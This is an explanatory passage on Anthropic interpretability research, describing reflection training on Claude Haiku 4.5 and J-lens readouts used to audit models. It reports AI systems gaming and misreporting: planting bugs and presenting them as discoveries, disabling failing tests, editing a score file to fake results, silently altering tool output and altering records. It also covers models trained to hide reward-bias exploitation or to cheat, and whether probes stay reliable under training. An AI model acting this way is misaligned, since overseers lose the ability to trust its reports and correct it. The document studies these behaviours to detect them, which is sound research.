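The Anthropic team behind *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

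1. They started the model on ten thousand tasks and stopped each one at a random point. In some, the model had already done something wrong, such as disabling a test that its code had failed.
2. They added a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a short reflection, with help from twenty principles in the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.
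4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection without them. The training did not reward any change in how the model carried out the tasks.

The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted one itself. The model had to write a progress report, which was scored from 0 for openly admitting that the bug was planted to 1 for presenting it as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Another test used 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, such as by exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. The average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the order.

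The J-lens now showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" before the model began its answer. To find out whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for such words from both versions of the model:

| Test | Original model | After reflection training | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
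| Hidden orders | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors almost eliminated the benefit of the training in the reports on planted bugs, where the difference between the two models fell from 0.18 to 0.03. In the role-plays, the difference only fell from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement there must have come from something other than the vectors. Removing them also made the original model more deceptive in the role-plays, so part of the trained model's decline had nothing to do with the new training.

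One of the study's outside reviewers liked the technique but considered it weak evidence for the workspace theory, because other theories of how language models work could have led to the same experiment. The ablation test doesn't fully answer this objection. It shows that the trained model relies on representations of ethical words, but ordinary training on honest answers might strengthen those representations too. Comparing it with a model trained directly on honest reports would help to settle the question, and would also show whether the new technique is worth using.

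Training a model against an internal signal can make that signal less informative, because the model may learn to change the signal while keeping the behaviour. Reflection training doesn't reward the model for changing its J-lens readings, so the lens could still serve as a check afterwards. Alfano and colleagues want to investigate whether probe scores can be useful in training, and they regard the robustness of probes to such training as an open problem.

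### Explaining what a model did

After an incident, a transcript usually shows what a model did but may not show why. Investigators who have the weights and the full text can run the text through the model again to recompute its activations. This works only if the text is genuine. If an agent has altered the record, as in the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators will get the activations for the altered version.

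Anthropic used the J-lens in this way when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one session, the model had to find a bug in an operating system's core program. It failed, then decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The word "panic" appeared in the J-lens readout at the comma where the model changed its plan. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another session, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The readout included "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" while it typed the false results.

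The transcripts alone proved that the results were false. The readouts are evidence against an honest mistake, since the model seems to have represented the results as fabricated while producing them. The difference affects what to do next, because better instructions might fix confusion but not deliberate deception.

A suspicious word in a readout can also have an innocent source. In a third session, a tool returned a wrong value and the model replaced it with the correct one without saying so. The word "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything, and the researchers trace it to the model's instructions, which described tool calls as private. An investigator who saw only the word might have concluded that the model was already planning to deceive.

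The same study tested the J-lens on models with known flaws. Other researchers had trained one model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 in the J-lens readout even on prompts unrelated to those biases, and never appeared for a comparison model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. The J-lens readout would have given an auditor a strong lead, although training on such a narrow aim may make the aim unusually easy to find.

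Another model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When it began answering ordinary programming requests, the J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". But many of these words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had been rewarded for cheating. The readout could therefore help an investigator find a model that had learned about cheating, but it could not prove that the model cheated.

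In each of these cases, the readout suggests an explanation that investigators can test with simpler methods. For the invented bug, they could repeat the task and tell the model that it is acceptable to find nothing. If the model then stopped inventing bugs, pressure to report one would be the likely cause. If it continued, they would have more reason to study its internals.
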